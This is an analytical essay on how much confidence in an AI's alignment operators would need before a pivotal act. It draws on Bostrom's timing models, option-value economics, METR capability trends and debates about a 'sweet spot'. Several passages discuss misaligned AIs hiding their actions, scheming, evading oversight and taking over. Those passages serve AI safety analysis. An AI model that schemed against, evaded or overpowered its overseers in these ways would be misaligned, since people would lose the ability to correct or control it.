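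One commenter also wanted the model to include an outcome worse than death. He expects near misses at alignment to typically lead to such outcomes, for example an AI that obeys a few powerful people and lets them dominate everyone else forever. Bostrom's model leaves this out, because its worst outcome is that everyone dies. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, but he treats this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of misalignment. That reasoning holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

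### Counting future generations

Bostrom's result depends on counting only people now alive. They will all die within about a century if nobody cures aging, so by his measure everyone dying early would mean losing an average of 40 years each. If future generations count too, never launching is no longer nearly the same as human extinction, because today's people would still have descendants, who might build a safer superintelligence later.

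Suppose humanity would still have an 80 percent chance of eventually reaching an equally good future if it did not launch superintelligence now. For someone who cares mainly about the long run, *V* is then 0.8 and the required confidence is 80 percent. Two people who agree about every fact could arrive at Bostrom's 3 percent and this 80 percent. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, from a viewpoint that counts all possible future people, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

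Even a little concern for future generations can push the best time to launch back by years. A forum commenter recalculated Bostrom's timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to protect later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. These people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

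The same commenter asked readers to compare a launch that has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone with one that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The go/no-go model scores them equally. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children, so anyone who cares about future generations should think the gamble even worse. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing technology to progress, even when the expected results match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Neither reply gives weight to future generations, which the comparison was meant to bring up.

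People have long disagreed about how much weight future generations should have. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* summarizes the usual argument for waiting, which is that protecting all future generations from extinction matters vastly more than the medical benefits people now alive would lose. It then questions whether utilitarianism supports that argument. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that nobody can predict the effects of a decision so far into the future. For example, almost no one would accept a devastating war because somebody had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years.

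That objection is weaker for extinction than for most long-range forecasts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Bostrom's paper appeared, pointed out in the discussion that if everyone in a country dies, it is easy to predict that the country will no longer exist. He also thinks people plainly care about this, and expects that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone lived out a happy life. Another commenter doubted that people care much, citing falling birth rates and a study in which people, when asked directly, did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But people can give future generations some weight without thinking extinction uniquely bad, and the recalculation suggests that a modest weight is enough to change the answer.

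For a pivotal act, counting future generations can lower the required confidence instead of raising it. Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence with nobody ever building it, but without a pivotal act, somebody else would usually build it soon. Suppose a rival is about to launch an AI with a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and a pivotal act would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for a century, after which people could do so safely. Someone who cares mainly about the long run would need only 10 percent confidence to support the act.

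Someone who cares only about how long people now alive will live should oppose the pivotal act at any level of confidence. On Bostrom's figures, the rival's launch gives each person a one in ten chance of 1,400 more years, or 140 on average. A successful pivotal act gives them only the 40 years they would have had anyway, since they will all be dead before the century is over. If the act instead delayed superintelligence by ten years, about 78 percent of them would live to see a safe launch, and their average would rise to about 1,100 years. Someone with this view should then support the act if the AI carrying it out had at least a 13 percent chance of being aligned.

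## How the chance to wait and learn changes the required confidence

The break-even formula assumes that the operators must act now or never. In practice they may be able to wait, study the AI, and decide later. Acting now then has to be better than waiting, as well as better than a treaty or any other alternative, which can raise the required confidence well above the formula's result. The size of the increase depends on what the operators would learn by waiting and what might go wrong in the meantime.

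### The option value of waiting

Economists analyzed this problem in the 1970s for decisions about land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it in the future. Development is irreversible, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. If people expect to learn more, preserving it is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because they can use what they learn to decide whether to develop it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a plan for a ring highway around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

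The OECD calls this additional value quasi-option value, meaning the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. A related result, the irreversibility effect, is that people who expect to learn more should commit themselves less today. In *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, Rauchs and Willinger (1996) report that participants' choices strongly supported this effect, so the reasoning seems to come fairly naturally to people.

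Suppose that an aligned AI would succeed at the pivotal act and a misaligned one would destroy everything. For illustration, let success be worth 1, destruction 0, and a treaty that the operators could adopt instead, now or later, 0.6. If the operators cannot learn anything by waiting, the pivotal act requires 60 percent confidence that the AI is aligned.

Now suppose that they can delay the decision, and that at the end of the delay a test will reveal for certain whether the AI is aligned. The hazard of waiting is 10 percent, and a catastrophe during the delay would leave them with nothing. If the AI passes the test, the operators act and get 1. If it fails, they adopt the treaty and get 0.6. Where *p* is the probability that the AI is aligned, waiting is worth

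0.9 × (*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*)) = 0.54 + 0.36*p*.

Acting at once is worth *p*, so it is better than waiting only if 0.64*p* is more than 0.54. The required confidence is therefore about 84 percent. More generally, if the alternative is worth *V* and the hazard of the delay is *c*, acting at once is better than waiting when

*p* > (1 − *c*)*V* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*V*).

Operators who are 70 percent confident should act if they can choose only once, but wait if they can have the test. Operators who are less than about 17 percent confident should adopt the treaty immediately, because a favorable test result is too unlikely to justify the hazard.

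As the hazard rises, waiting loses its advantage. When the hazard reaches about 29 percent, the formula again gives a required confidence of 60 percent, so the chance to learn no longer makes any difference. A weaker test, which all aligned AIs and some misaligned ones pass, also reduces the advantage of waiting.

| Hazard of the delay | Test catches every misaligned AI | Test catches half of them | Test catches a quarter |
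|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 97% | 94% |
| 5% | 92% | 85% | 74% |
| 10% | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| 20% | 71% | 60% | 60% |
| 29% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

*Required confidence for acting at once when the alternative is worth 0.6. Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

False alarms also weaken a test. If a test catches every misaligned AI but fails a fifth of the aligned ones, the required confidence at a 10 percent hazard drops from 84 to 76 percent. But when waiting is nearly safe, even a poor test is worth having. At a 1 percent hazard, a test that misses three quarters of misaligned AIs raises the required confidence from 60 to 94 percent.

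The example assumes that the operators can escape the hazard by adopting the treaty at once. If the treaty takes effect slowly, its value of 0.6 may already reflect the danger from rivals during the delay. The required confidence then rises slightly, to 86 percent, because operators who get through the delay safely have a better alternative than before.

The result also depends on failure being unrecoverable. If a failed act caused a loss of only 0.01, acting at once would be worth 0.59 + 0.41*p*, which is more than waiting at every value of *p*. The operators should not accept a 10 percent hazard to avoid such a small loss, so the required confidence would stay at 2.4 percent.

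Economists use two measures of option value. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value measures what learning adds if people wait, while the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made familiar measures the net value of waiting. For operators who are 70 percent confident, waiting is worth about 0.79 with the test and 0.63 without it, so the quasi-option value is 0.16. But acting at once is worth 0.70, so the net value of waiting is only 0.09. An argument that delay "preserves option value" may establish only the quasi-option value, and the operators need the net value.

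### When the irreversibility effect fails

For an all-or-nothing choice, the prospect of better information never lowers the confidence required to act now. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a short proof. Later information is useless to someone who has already committed, so its quality doesn't affect the value of committing now. The value of waiting, however, never falls as the information improves. Anyone who would wait for a weak test would therefore also wait for a strong one, which is why the required confidence in the table never rises from left to right. Acting now can still be better than waiting.

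A pivotal act is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but many decisions around it are matters of degree, such as how many copies of the AI to run or how much equipment to let it control. Epstein found that the effect can reverse for choices like these. In one example, a person divides her wealth between spending and saving, and will later learn what return her savings can earn. The prospect of learning gives her a reason to save more, because she can't get back money she has spent. But the information will also make her better off on average, which lets her spend more now. She saves more if she is willing to move spending from one period to another, and less if she strongly prefers to spend about the same amount in each.

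For substances that may turn out to be toxic, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting consumption sooner only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means, roughly, how strongly uncertainty about the future makes people set something aside for it. Whether a given population meets that condition is an empirical question, so expecting to know more later does not settle how cautious to be today.

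In another of Epstein's examples, a firm must buy machinery before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterward. Better information may lead it to buy either more machinery or less. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that this is not a real exception, because buying less is not always the flexible choice. If workers cannot replace machines, a firm with few machines cannot expand when the price turns out to be high. They accept that the savings example violates the effect, but consider it a special case.

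Their point about flexibility applies to pivotal acts too. Acting might keep more choices open than waiting, though people usually assume the opposite. If the operators could rely on a corrigible AI to halt everyone's AI development for ten years and then stand down, people might have more choices, and more time to learn, than if the operators waited six months while a rival caught up. The prospect of learning would then be a reason to act sooner.

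### Waiting for the AI to become safer

Operators can learn more about an AI by testing it, but testing doesn't change the AI. They might also wait for research to make the AI safer. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* observes that delay can be better than acting only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action itself to improve. It adds that delay often gradually reduces the total benefit and sometimes misses the opportunity.

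Binder (2021) built what Bostrom calls a minimalist model of this trade-off. It distinguishes the risk of remaining in a vulnerable state, which accumulates every year, from the risk of the transition out of that state, which people face once. Let *h* be the hazard of waiting per year, *a* the current probability that using the AI would end in catastrophe, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If the operators wait *t* years, they reach a good future with probability

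*e*^(−*ht*) × (1 − *a*),

where the first factor is the chance of surviving the delay and the second is the chance that the AI then works safely.

Waiting slightly longer has two effects. It reduces the remaining risk at a rate of *ra*, and it exposes a future that has a 1 − *a* chance of going well to an additional hazard of *h*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

*ra* > *h*(1 − *a*),

and the operators should use the AI once *a* has fallen to *h* / (*h* + *r*). The required confidence is the remainder, *r* / (*h* + *r*).

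| Hazard of waiting per year (*h*) | Required confidence | Wait if the risk is now 50% | Overall chance of a good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 39 years | 95% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 17 years | 77% |
| 0.1 | 50% | None | 50% |

*Safety work reduces the AI's risk at a rate of 0.1 per year. Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

If the rate *r* is 0.1, safety work removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A developer in a stable world should then wait for near certainty, but one who faces a 10 percent hazard each year should act at 50 percent confidence. The required confidence also depends on how quickly the AI becomes safer. With a 1 percent annual hazard, it is 50 percent if *r* is 0.01 and 98 percent if *r* is 0.5. Faster safety progress raises the required confidence because each additional year of waiting removes more of the risk.

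If safety work stops making progress, the required confidence falls to zero. A constant hazard would eventually destroy humanity, so any chance of escaping it would be better than none. This assumes that only the AI can reduce the hazard and that no outcome is worse than extinction. If a treaty could also reduce the hazard, the required confidence could not fall below the treaty's value.

Binder adds that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government that might lose a nuclear war faces a larger hazard than humanity does, since a war could destroy the country without causing human extinction. If *h* is 0.001 for humanity but 0.01 for the government, humanity should want 99 percent confidence, while the government would act at 91 percent. He also worries that publishing a new safety technique could increase the danger, because it could make an AI safe enough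 for such a government to use while the risk is still too high for everyone else.

Suppose a published technique cuts the AI's risk from 15 to 5 percent and the government acts at once. Without the technique, it would have waited about five years and then acted at a risk of 9 percent, which is worse. Publishing therefore does harm only if something would have stopped the government during those five years, or if somebody else would have acted first with a safer system.

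Binder's formula can require surprisingly little confidence for a pivotal act. If rivals were about to catch up and the hazard was 0.5 a year, developers whose AI was becoming safer at a rate of 0.1 should act at 17 percent confidence. But the hazard may vary over time. A developer with a secure lead of six months faces little danger from rivals until the lead runs out, so it should normally use most of those months to make the AI safer, even if it would have to act soon afterward. Safety work may also go much faster in those months.

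### Bostrom's models of pausing and testing

Bostrom models the timing of a superintelligence launch in more detail. As in his choice between launching now and never launching, he counts only people now alive, so waiting is harmful mainly because people die of ordinary causes before they can benefit. At a life expectancy of 40 years, the risk of such a death is about 2.5 percent a year. In Binder's formula, this hazard of 0.025 and safety progress of 0.1 imply a required confidence of 80 percent, far above the 3 percent required when waiting is not an option.

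In the basic timing model, the AI's risk declines steadily. Bostrom finds that people should usually launch at once if the initial risk is low. If it is higher, they should wait, but typically for less than ten years. The delay is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because very fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary, and with very slow progress, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

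Bostrom's multiphase model drops the assumption of steady safety progress. The first phase lasts until AGI exists, and he considers lengths of 0, 5, 10, and 20 years. Researchers make moderate progress in this phase because they can study only earlier systems and don't know exactly how AGI will work. Once AGI exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it might fail, modify it directly, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a burst of progress in the first weeks or months. Progress stays fast for about another year, returns to its earlier pace for several years, and then becomes very slow as researchers run out of tractable problems.

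Under these assumptions, the best pause after AGI arrives often lasts a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, Bostrom finds that people should hurry through the first phase, when safety work is less productive, to reach the burst of progress sooner. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

The best length for the pause also depends on how dangerous the world is during it. By then, weaker AI systems might have spread the ability to make biological weapons, or raised the stakes between countries enough to cause a major war. If the death rate doubled when AGI arrived, the best pause would be somewhat shorter. A breakthrough against aging would make it longer. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. They might then reasonably wait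 50 years for a much safer launch, because that wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now.

The advice to pause briefly depends heavily on the assumption that there will be a burst of progress. Bostrom supports this assumption with plausible reasoning about what researchers could do with the real system, but he has no measurements of such a system. If the worst problems appear only when the AI is free to act, as Yudkowsky expects, researchers working with a restricted copy might make much less progress.

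Steady improvement would still leave people unsure how safe a particular AI is, so Bostrom adds tests to the model. When AGI arrives, its probability of causing a catastrophe may be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95, or 99 percent, and the developers consider each figure equally likely. Safety work then reduces the risk at the rates in the multiphase model. Each time the remaining risk falls by another fifth, the developers run a new test. The AI's probability of failing it equals its current risk of causing a catastrophe.

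The average risk at the start is 50 percent. If we ignore the safety work between tests, one pass would lower the developers' estimate to about 20 percent, a second to 12 percent, and a third to 9 percent. A failure on the first test would raise it to about 80 percent. The early results are very informative because they separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they are much less useful for telling a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, since systems at either level usually pass.

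The solution to this model is a rule for what the developers should do after each possible series of test results. They launch early if the AI keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. No single launch date can do as well, because a date that suits a fairly safe AI is too early for a dangerous one, and the developers do not know in advance which they have. When the initial risk is not high, they usually launch within a year or two. Testing improves the expected result only slightly in the model, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision.

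The required confidence also changes over time under such a policy. Suppose the hazard of waiting is 0.05 a year and safety progress slows as Bostrom expects. In Binder's formula, the required confidence is 98 percent while the risk is falling at a rate of 2 a year, 67 percent when the rate is 0.1, and 17 percent when it is 0.01. Developers should demand high confidence while they are learning quickly and accept less when they have little left to learn. But a developer who is tired of waiting could claim too soon that research has stalled, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check.

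### Learning from time and learning from use

In the models so far, people learn by studying the AI before they use it. With most technologies, people also learn through use, which can make the chance to learn a reason to start sooner rather than delay.

Economists have taken both sides over AI adoption in the wider economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a new technology over time, however little they use it. Each sector of their model economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. They suggest secondary schools as a real example, since it may be impossible to remove AI from them even after it proves to harm learning.

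The longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and that if it does, the disaster would arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. After ten years without one, their estimate would fall to about 27 percent. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up only when it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

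They also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. If a disaster occurs, a more capable technology does more harm in the sectors that cannot stop using it. The benefits lost to a short delay are also small compared with the very large benefits still to come. In the short run, the technology's growing advantage over the old one can outweigh these effects.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that many harms appear only when people use a technology. A laboratory may discover the technology's direct effects but not how students, workers, or social media users will change their behavior in response. His model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a harmful technology in the first equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so people learn nothing about its harms if nobody adopts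 it.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also causes damage of 2 if the technology is harmful. If people could not learn, they should adopt it only when the probability of harm is below 50 percent. If they can learn from use and abandon the technology later, they should adopt it fully even at 60 percent, because what they learn is worth the risk of a bad first period. Learning therefore speeds up adoption when adoption is reversible.

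If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn can lower or raise initial adoption, depending on how likely people think harm is. At a 40 percent probability of harm, they should adopt the technology in about three quarters of the economy during the first period instead of all of it, so that they can keep it out of the rest if it proves harmful. At 52 percent, they should adopt it in a little under half of the economy, though they would not adopt it at all without the chance to learn. Gans therefore sees a case for large trials even when they are irreversible.

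A pivotal act gives its operators little chance to learn before they are committed. They cannot carry out three quarters of it, see whether the AI is misaligned, and withhold the rest, because a misaligned AI could by then prevent them from doing so. The harms Gans considers, such as unemployment, misinformation, and weaker computer security, would still leave governments able to respond.

With the same illustrative numbers and a 40 percent probability of harm, full adoption is worth 0.8 over the two periods if people can reverse it, because they will drop a harmful technology after the first. It is worth only 0.4 if they cannot reverse it. Waiting one period for a laboratory that detects 80 percent of harmful technologies is worth 0.52. People should therefore adopt immediately if they can reverse the decision, but should wait for the laboratory if their only choices are irreversible full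 adoption and delay.

The operators of a pivotal act are in the second position, and a year without a disaster would not reassure them as it does the society that Acemoglu and Lensman describe. If the AI was switched off all year, the absence of a disaster is no evidence that it is aligned. The operators could instead use it for ordinary research during the delay and watch how it behaves. They would then learn from its use while mistakes might still be recoverable. The value of what they learned would depend on whether the AI's behavior in ordinary work predicts its behavior once it has the power to carry out the act.

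## How a higher required confidence narrows the window

Irreversibility, the risk of retaliation, and the chance to test an AI first can all raise the confidence operators need before a pivotal act. Requiring more confidence narrows the window by an amount that depends on how quickly trust in an AI's alignment falls as its capability rises.

### The upper threshold

For illustration, let the probability that a system of capability *c* is aligned be

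1 / (1 + exp(*c* − 10)),

where exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*. This curve is close to 1 for weak systems, passes 50 percent at level 10, and approaches 0 for very strong ones. Let the lower threshold be level 7. If the operators require a confidence of *q*, the upper threshold is

10 − ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)).

When the required confidence is 50 percent, the upper threshold is 10 and the window is 3 units wide. At 90 percent, the threshold falls to 7.8 and the window narrows to 0.8 units. At 95 percent, only 0.06 units remain. A system at level 7, the bottom of the window, is about 95.3 percent likely to be aligned, so any requirement stricter than that leaves the window empty. Raising the requirement from 50 to 90 percent lowers the upper threshold by 2.2 units, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent lowers it by another 2.4.

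The break-even formula shows how much of this narrowing comes from irreversibility. When the best alternative is worth 0.6, the required confidence is 2.4 percent if failure is recoverable and 60 percent if it is total. This increase lowers the upper threshold from 13.7 to 9.6, which narrows the window by about four units, to 2.6. In a fairly safe world, where an irreversible act requires 90 percent confidence, the window is only 0.8 units wide.

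Confidence falls gradually around the upper threshold. Operators who require 90 percent confidence but use a system at level 7.9 have 89 percent, so a small overshoot does little harm on average. Overshooting by a whole unit would leave them with 77 percent.

The width of the window also depends on how steeply trust declines. If trust declined twice as steeply around level 10, a system at level 7 would be 99.8 percent likely to be aligned, and the window would be 0.7 units wide even at a required confidence of 99 percent. If it declined half as steeply, a system at level 7 would be 82 percent likely to be aligned, and there would be no window at a required confidence of 90 percent. A sudden loss of trust is therefore better for the operators than a gradual one, as long as it comes well above the lower threshold.

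Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He thinks problems become particularly likely once AI systems become more powerful than humans, because they can then do many more things, including hiding their actions. Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act takes more than human ability. If both are right, trust in AI systems drops before any of them can carry out the act.

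### The lower threshold moves too

So far, every system at level 7 or above has counted as able to carry out the act. But an aligned AI might still bungle it, and if rivals responded with nuclear weapons, the operators might not get another attempt. They would then need to be confident in the AI's competence as well as its goals.

Let the probability that an aligned system succeeds be

1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* − 7) / 0.5)).

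Competence is 50 percent at level 7, 88 percent at level 8, and 98 percent at level 9. Operators who demand 90 percent competence have to wait for level 8.1, but 90 percent confidence in alignment allows no level above 7.8.

| Required confidence | Upper threshold | Width if the lower threshold stays at 7 | Lower threshold if competence must meet the same figure | Width in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
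| 50% | 10.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 8.6 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 7.8 | 0.8 | 8.1 | Empty |
| 95% | 7.06 | 0.06 | 8.5 | Empty |
| 99% | 5.4 | Empty | 9.3 | Empty |

*Capability levels and widths in units. Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

Setting a separate standard for each risk is crude. If either kind of failure would destroy everything, the decision depends on the probability that the AI is both aligned and competent, which is the product of the two probabilities. This product peaks at about 79 percent near level 8.3, because weaker systems are more likely to bungle the act and stronger ones are harder to trust. If the alternative is worth 0.6, the operators could use any system between about levels 7.3 and 9.6, but if it is worth 0.8, no system is good enough.

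The lower threshold rises in this way only if operators who bungle the act cannot simply try again.

### How long the window stays open

If the best AI systems gain one unit of capability every four months, and the lower threshold stays at 7, they pass through the 50 percent window in twelve months, the 90 percent window in about three months, and the 95 percent window in a week. In that week the operators would have to recognize that their system was strong enough, choose a plan, and begin.

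A developer could instead stop at level 7 and keep its AI there while researchers worked on alignment. If their work shifted the whole curve upward by one unit a year, the developer could trust a level 7 system with 99 percent confidence only after about 19 months. By then, rivals who began at the same level and kept going would be nearly five units ahead.

Four months a unit is close to the measured pace of AI progress if one unit stands for a doubling of the "time horizon". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times people on a set of mostly software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The estimate from its previous set of tasks was 165 days, so the choice of tasks alone can change the apparent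 pace.

Progress may have sped up since then. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to using AI in research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. If a unit took two months instead of four, the three windows would last six months, seven weeks, and three or four days.

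These estimates mainly cover work whose success is easy to check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's newer evaluations, which include tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research probably needs a lot of such judgment, so AI may become much better at programming before it becomes much better at making AI safe.

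Figures from real research work also show rapid but uneven improvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, they went from 13 to 35 percent. They did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, which suggests that their time horizon more than doubled in seven months. But in October they still failed at most two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR had estimated in February that a leading model had a horizon of about 12 hours.

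In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He adds that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. For a pivotal act, a success rate of 80 percent or higher is more relevant than one of 50 percent.

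In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points to METR's own list of ways its original tasks differ from real ones. None of the tasks involved other agents, and very few were punishing, whereas a pivotal act would involve opponents and might allow no mistakes. Artificial tasks can still show how quickly AI is improving at something, so Witkin's further claim that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI poses severe risks goes too far as a criticism of the trend. But a long time horizon on such tasks is weak evidence that a system has reached the lower threshold.

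The measurements are also imprecise. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 12-hour horizon, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. This range spans about 3.6 doublings, which is wider than the 50 percent window. Time horizons also measure only what a system can do, not how quickly its probability of alignment falls.

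### The sweet spot and the spicy zone

Carlsmith's sweet spot is the stage at which AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. AI systems at this stage might do alignment research, strengthen computer security, or help countries negotiate and verify agreements. Carlsmith thinks many such contributions could together achieve what others expect from a pivotal act, so an AI might enter the sweet spot well before it reached the window's lower threshold.

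The sweet spot's upper limit and the upper threshold also move for different reasons. Better computer security can raise the sweet spot's limit without revealing anything about an AI's goals, whereas raising the upper threshold requires better grounds for trusting those goals. A stricter standard of confidence still narrows the sweet spot, because people also have to be sure that the AI could not overpower them. Carlsmith's definition excludes any AI with a non-trivial chance of doing so.

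Carlsmith calls the region beyond the sweet spot the spicy zone, where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger within this zone is greater if the systems have many easy ways to take over, or if a few of them could do it without the others. In Yudkowsky's view, the whole window lies in the spicy zone.

On the invented scale, AI might become useful for safety at level 5 and able to overpower people at level 7. If AI advanced one unit every four months, developers would have eight months between those levels. If AI systems did enough alignment research in that time to shift the curve upward by two units, the 99 percent window, which had been empty, would run from 7 to 7.4. AIs that people can still control might therefore do work that makes it possible to trust stronger ones later.

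Carlsmith considers several ways this could go wrong. In the case he calls "no sweet spot," any AI capable enough to improve safety radically can already disempower humanity, and the dangerous ability might even come first. Or the sweet spot might exist but be so narrow that developers pass through it too quickly to benefit. They might also have enough time but fail to get useful safety work out of the systems. None of these possibilities by itself implies that the window is empty, since an AI that could overpower people might still deserve their trust.

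Carlsmith sees a case that developers who can slow down for only a limited time should do so inside the sweet spot, where AI can make the best use of the delay. He does not think the case is conclusive, because slowing down earlier might give governments and companies practice that makes later restraint easier, and because it is hard to believe a developer who races toward the danger while promising to slow down at the last moment.

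### Must an AI that can solve alignment already be dangerous?

Joe Rogero (2025), in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment*, defends something close to the "no sweet spot" view. He starts from a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Greenblatt imagined AIs that are almost perfectly aligned with what their developer wants and slightly better than the best human experts at AI research, safety research, philosophy, and most other work done on computers.

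Rogero thinks there is a 60 percent chance that humanity would essentially have lost if AIs with these abilities were misaligned. He is more than 90 percent confident that an AI able to solve alignment would be clever enough to wonder why it should. Human instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities, so a useful AI must be good at reconciling competing goals. If it also spends the equivalent of years studying the motives of AI systems, he expects it to discover that its own goals differ from people's. Weaker systems would probably be stumped or confidently wrong. He gives AI companies a 2 percent chance of finding and maintaining a capability level at which an AI can solve alignment but will not notice its own misalignment and act on it. This is partly because he expects them to rush past any such level to build more capable systems.

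In the comments below Rogero's post, Greenblatt agrees that such AIs would be a serious threat and would be hard to control while people were also getting useful work from them. He thinks they could probably take over without becoming any more capable if people deployed them widely for several years without strong countermeasures. He also expects them to understand their own motives. But he asks why their goals would conflict with people's. He considers it reasonably likely that AIs at this level would not scheme against people, even without a major advance in steering them, and that dedicated work could improve the odds.

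Rogero replies that misalignment is part of the premise, because people who knew how to build a powerful AI without misaligned goals would not need its help to solve alignment. Greenblatt answers that building such an AI may be much easier than solving alignment. He has in mind AIs barely capable enough to take over safety research. They would have to pursue the intended aims reliably while people depended on them, which includes accepting correction, but they would not have to share human values completely. Rogero doubts that the two tasks differ so much. He thinks anyone who understood even a weak AI's mind well enough to align it would have learned most of what aligning a superintelligence requires.

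Their main disagreement is therefore about the window, even though Rogero's title concerns the sweet spot. Both expect AIs that can fully automate alignment research to be dangerous if misaligned, but Greenblatt thinks these AIs are much more likely to be aligned than Rogero does. The strength of that defense depends on the required confidence. An AI that was "reasonably likely" not to scheme might satisfy someone who needed 60 percent confidence, but not someone who needed 95 percent.

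Greenblatt also expects weaker AIs to supply large amounts of labor for aligning the next, stronger systems. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, adds that people might get useful work from AIs that know they are misaligned. These proposals don't need an AI that can solve alignment alone. They would work best if the problem consists of many small tasks, since people could then check and combine the results. Another commenter, Simon Lermen, thinks alignment probably requires breakthroughs of genius. In that case, any window in which AI is both useful and safe would be smaller, because AI would have to be more capable to be useful but would be no safer.

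### Treating capability and safety as separate lines

All these accounts compare how capable AI is with how capable it can be while remaining safe. In the discussion below Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth questions this framing. He accepts a single scale of capability as a simplification, but he points out that an AI's safety depends on much else. A company that did everything right might be able to safely deploy a far more capable system than it could with its actual staff and internal coordination. Different companies also have different limits, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

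He also objects that the two lines are "very much not independent", and doubts that most measures affect only one of them. One could equally describe the situation by their average and their difference. Carlsmith agrees that the lines are not independent, but finds it natural to think of risk as growing with capability and of safety work as needing to keep up.

The objection matters most when people estimate how much time a safety measure would gain. For example, a training method might raise the upper threshold by 0.5 units but also make AI easier to improve. At 90 percent confidence, the window would grow from 0.8 to 1.3 units. If each unit now takes three months instead of four, the window lasts 3.9 months instead of 3.2. If each unit takes only two months, the window lasts 2.6 months, which is shorter than the original even though it spans more units.

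A model by EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, links the two lines directly. It divides the work AI does to build new AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes those systems harder to oversee or correct. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative systems by accident. More capable AI is better at both catching misbehavior and evading detection, so greater capability can help or harm oversight.

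Under EleutherAI's central assumptions, uncooperative work settles at about 25 percent of all AI labor, above the 10 percent that the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. In the median failing case, the uncooperative share passes 20 percent about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much as people do to AI development. In the fastest failures, it passes 20 percent after about five months. Many of the inputs are rough guesses, and modest changes to some of them bring the share below 10 percent.

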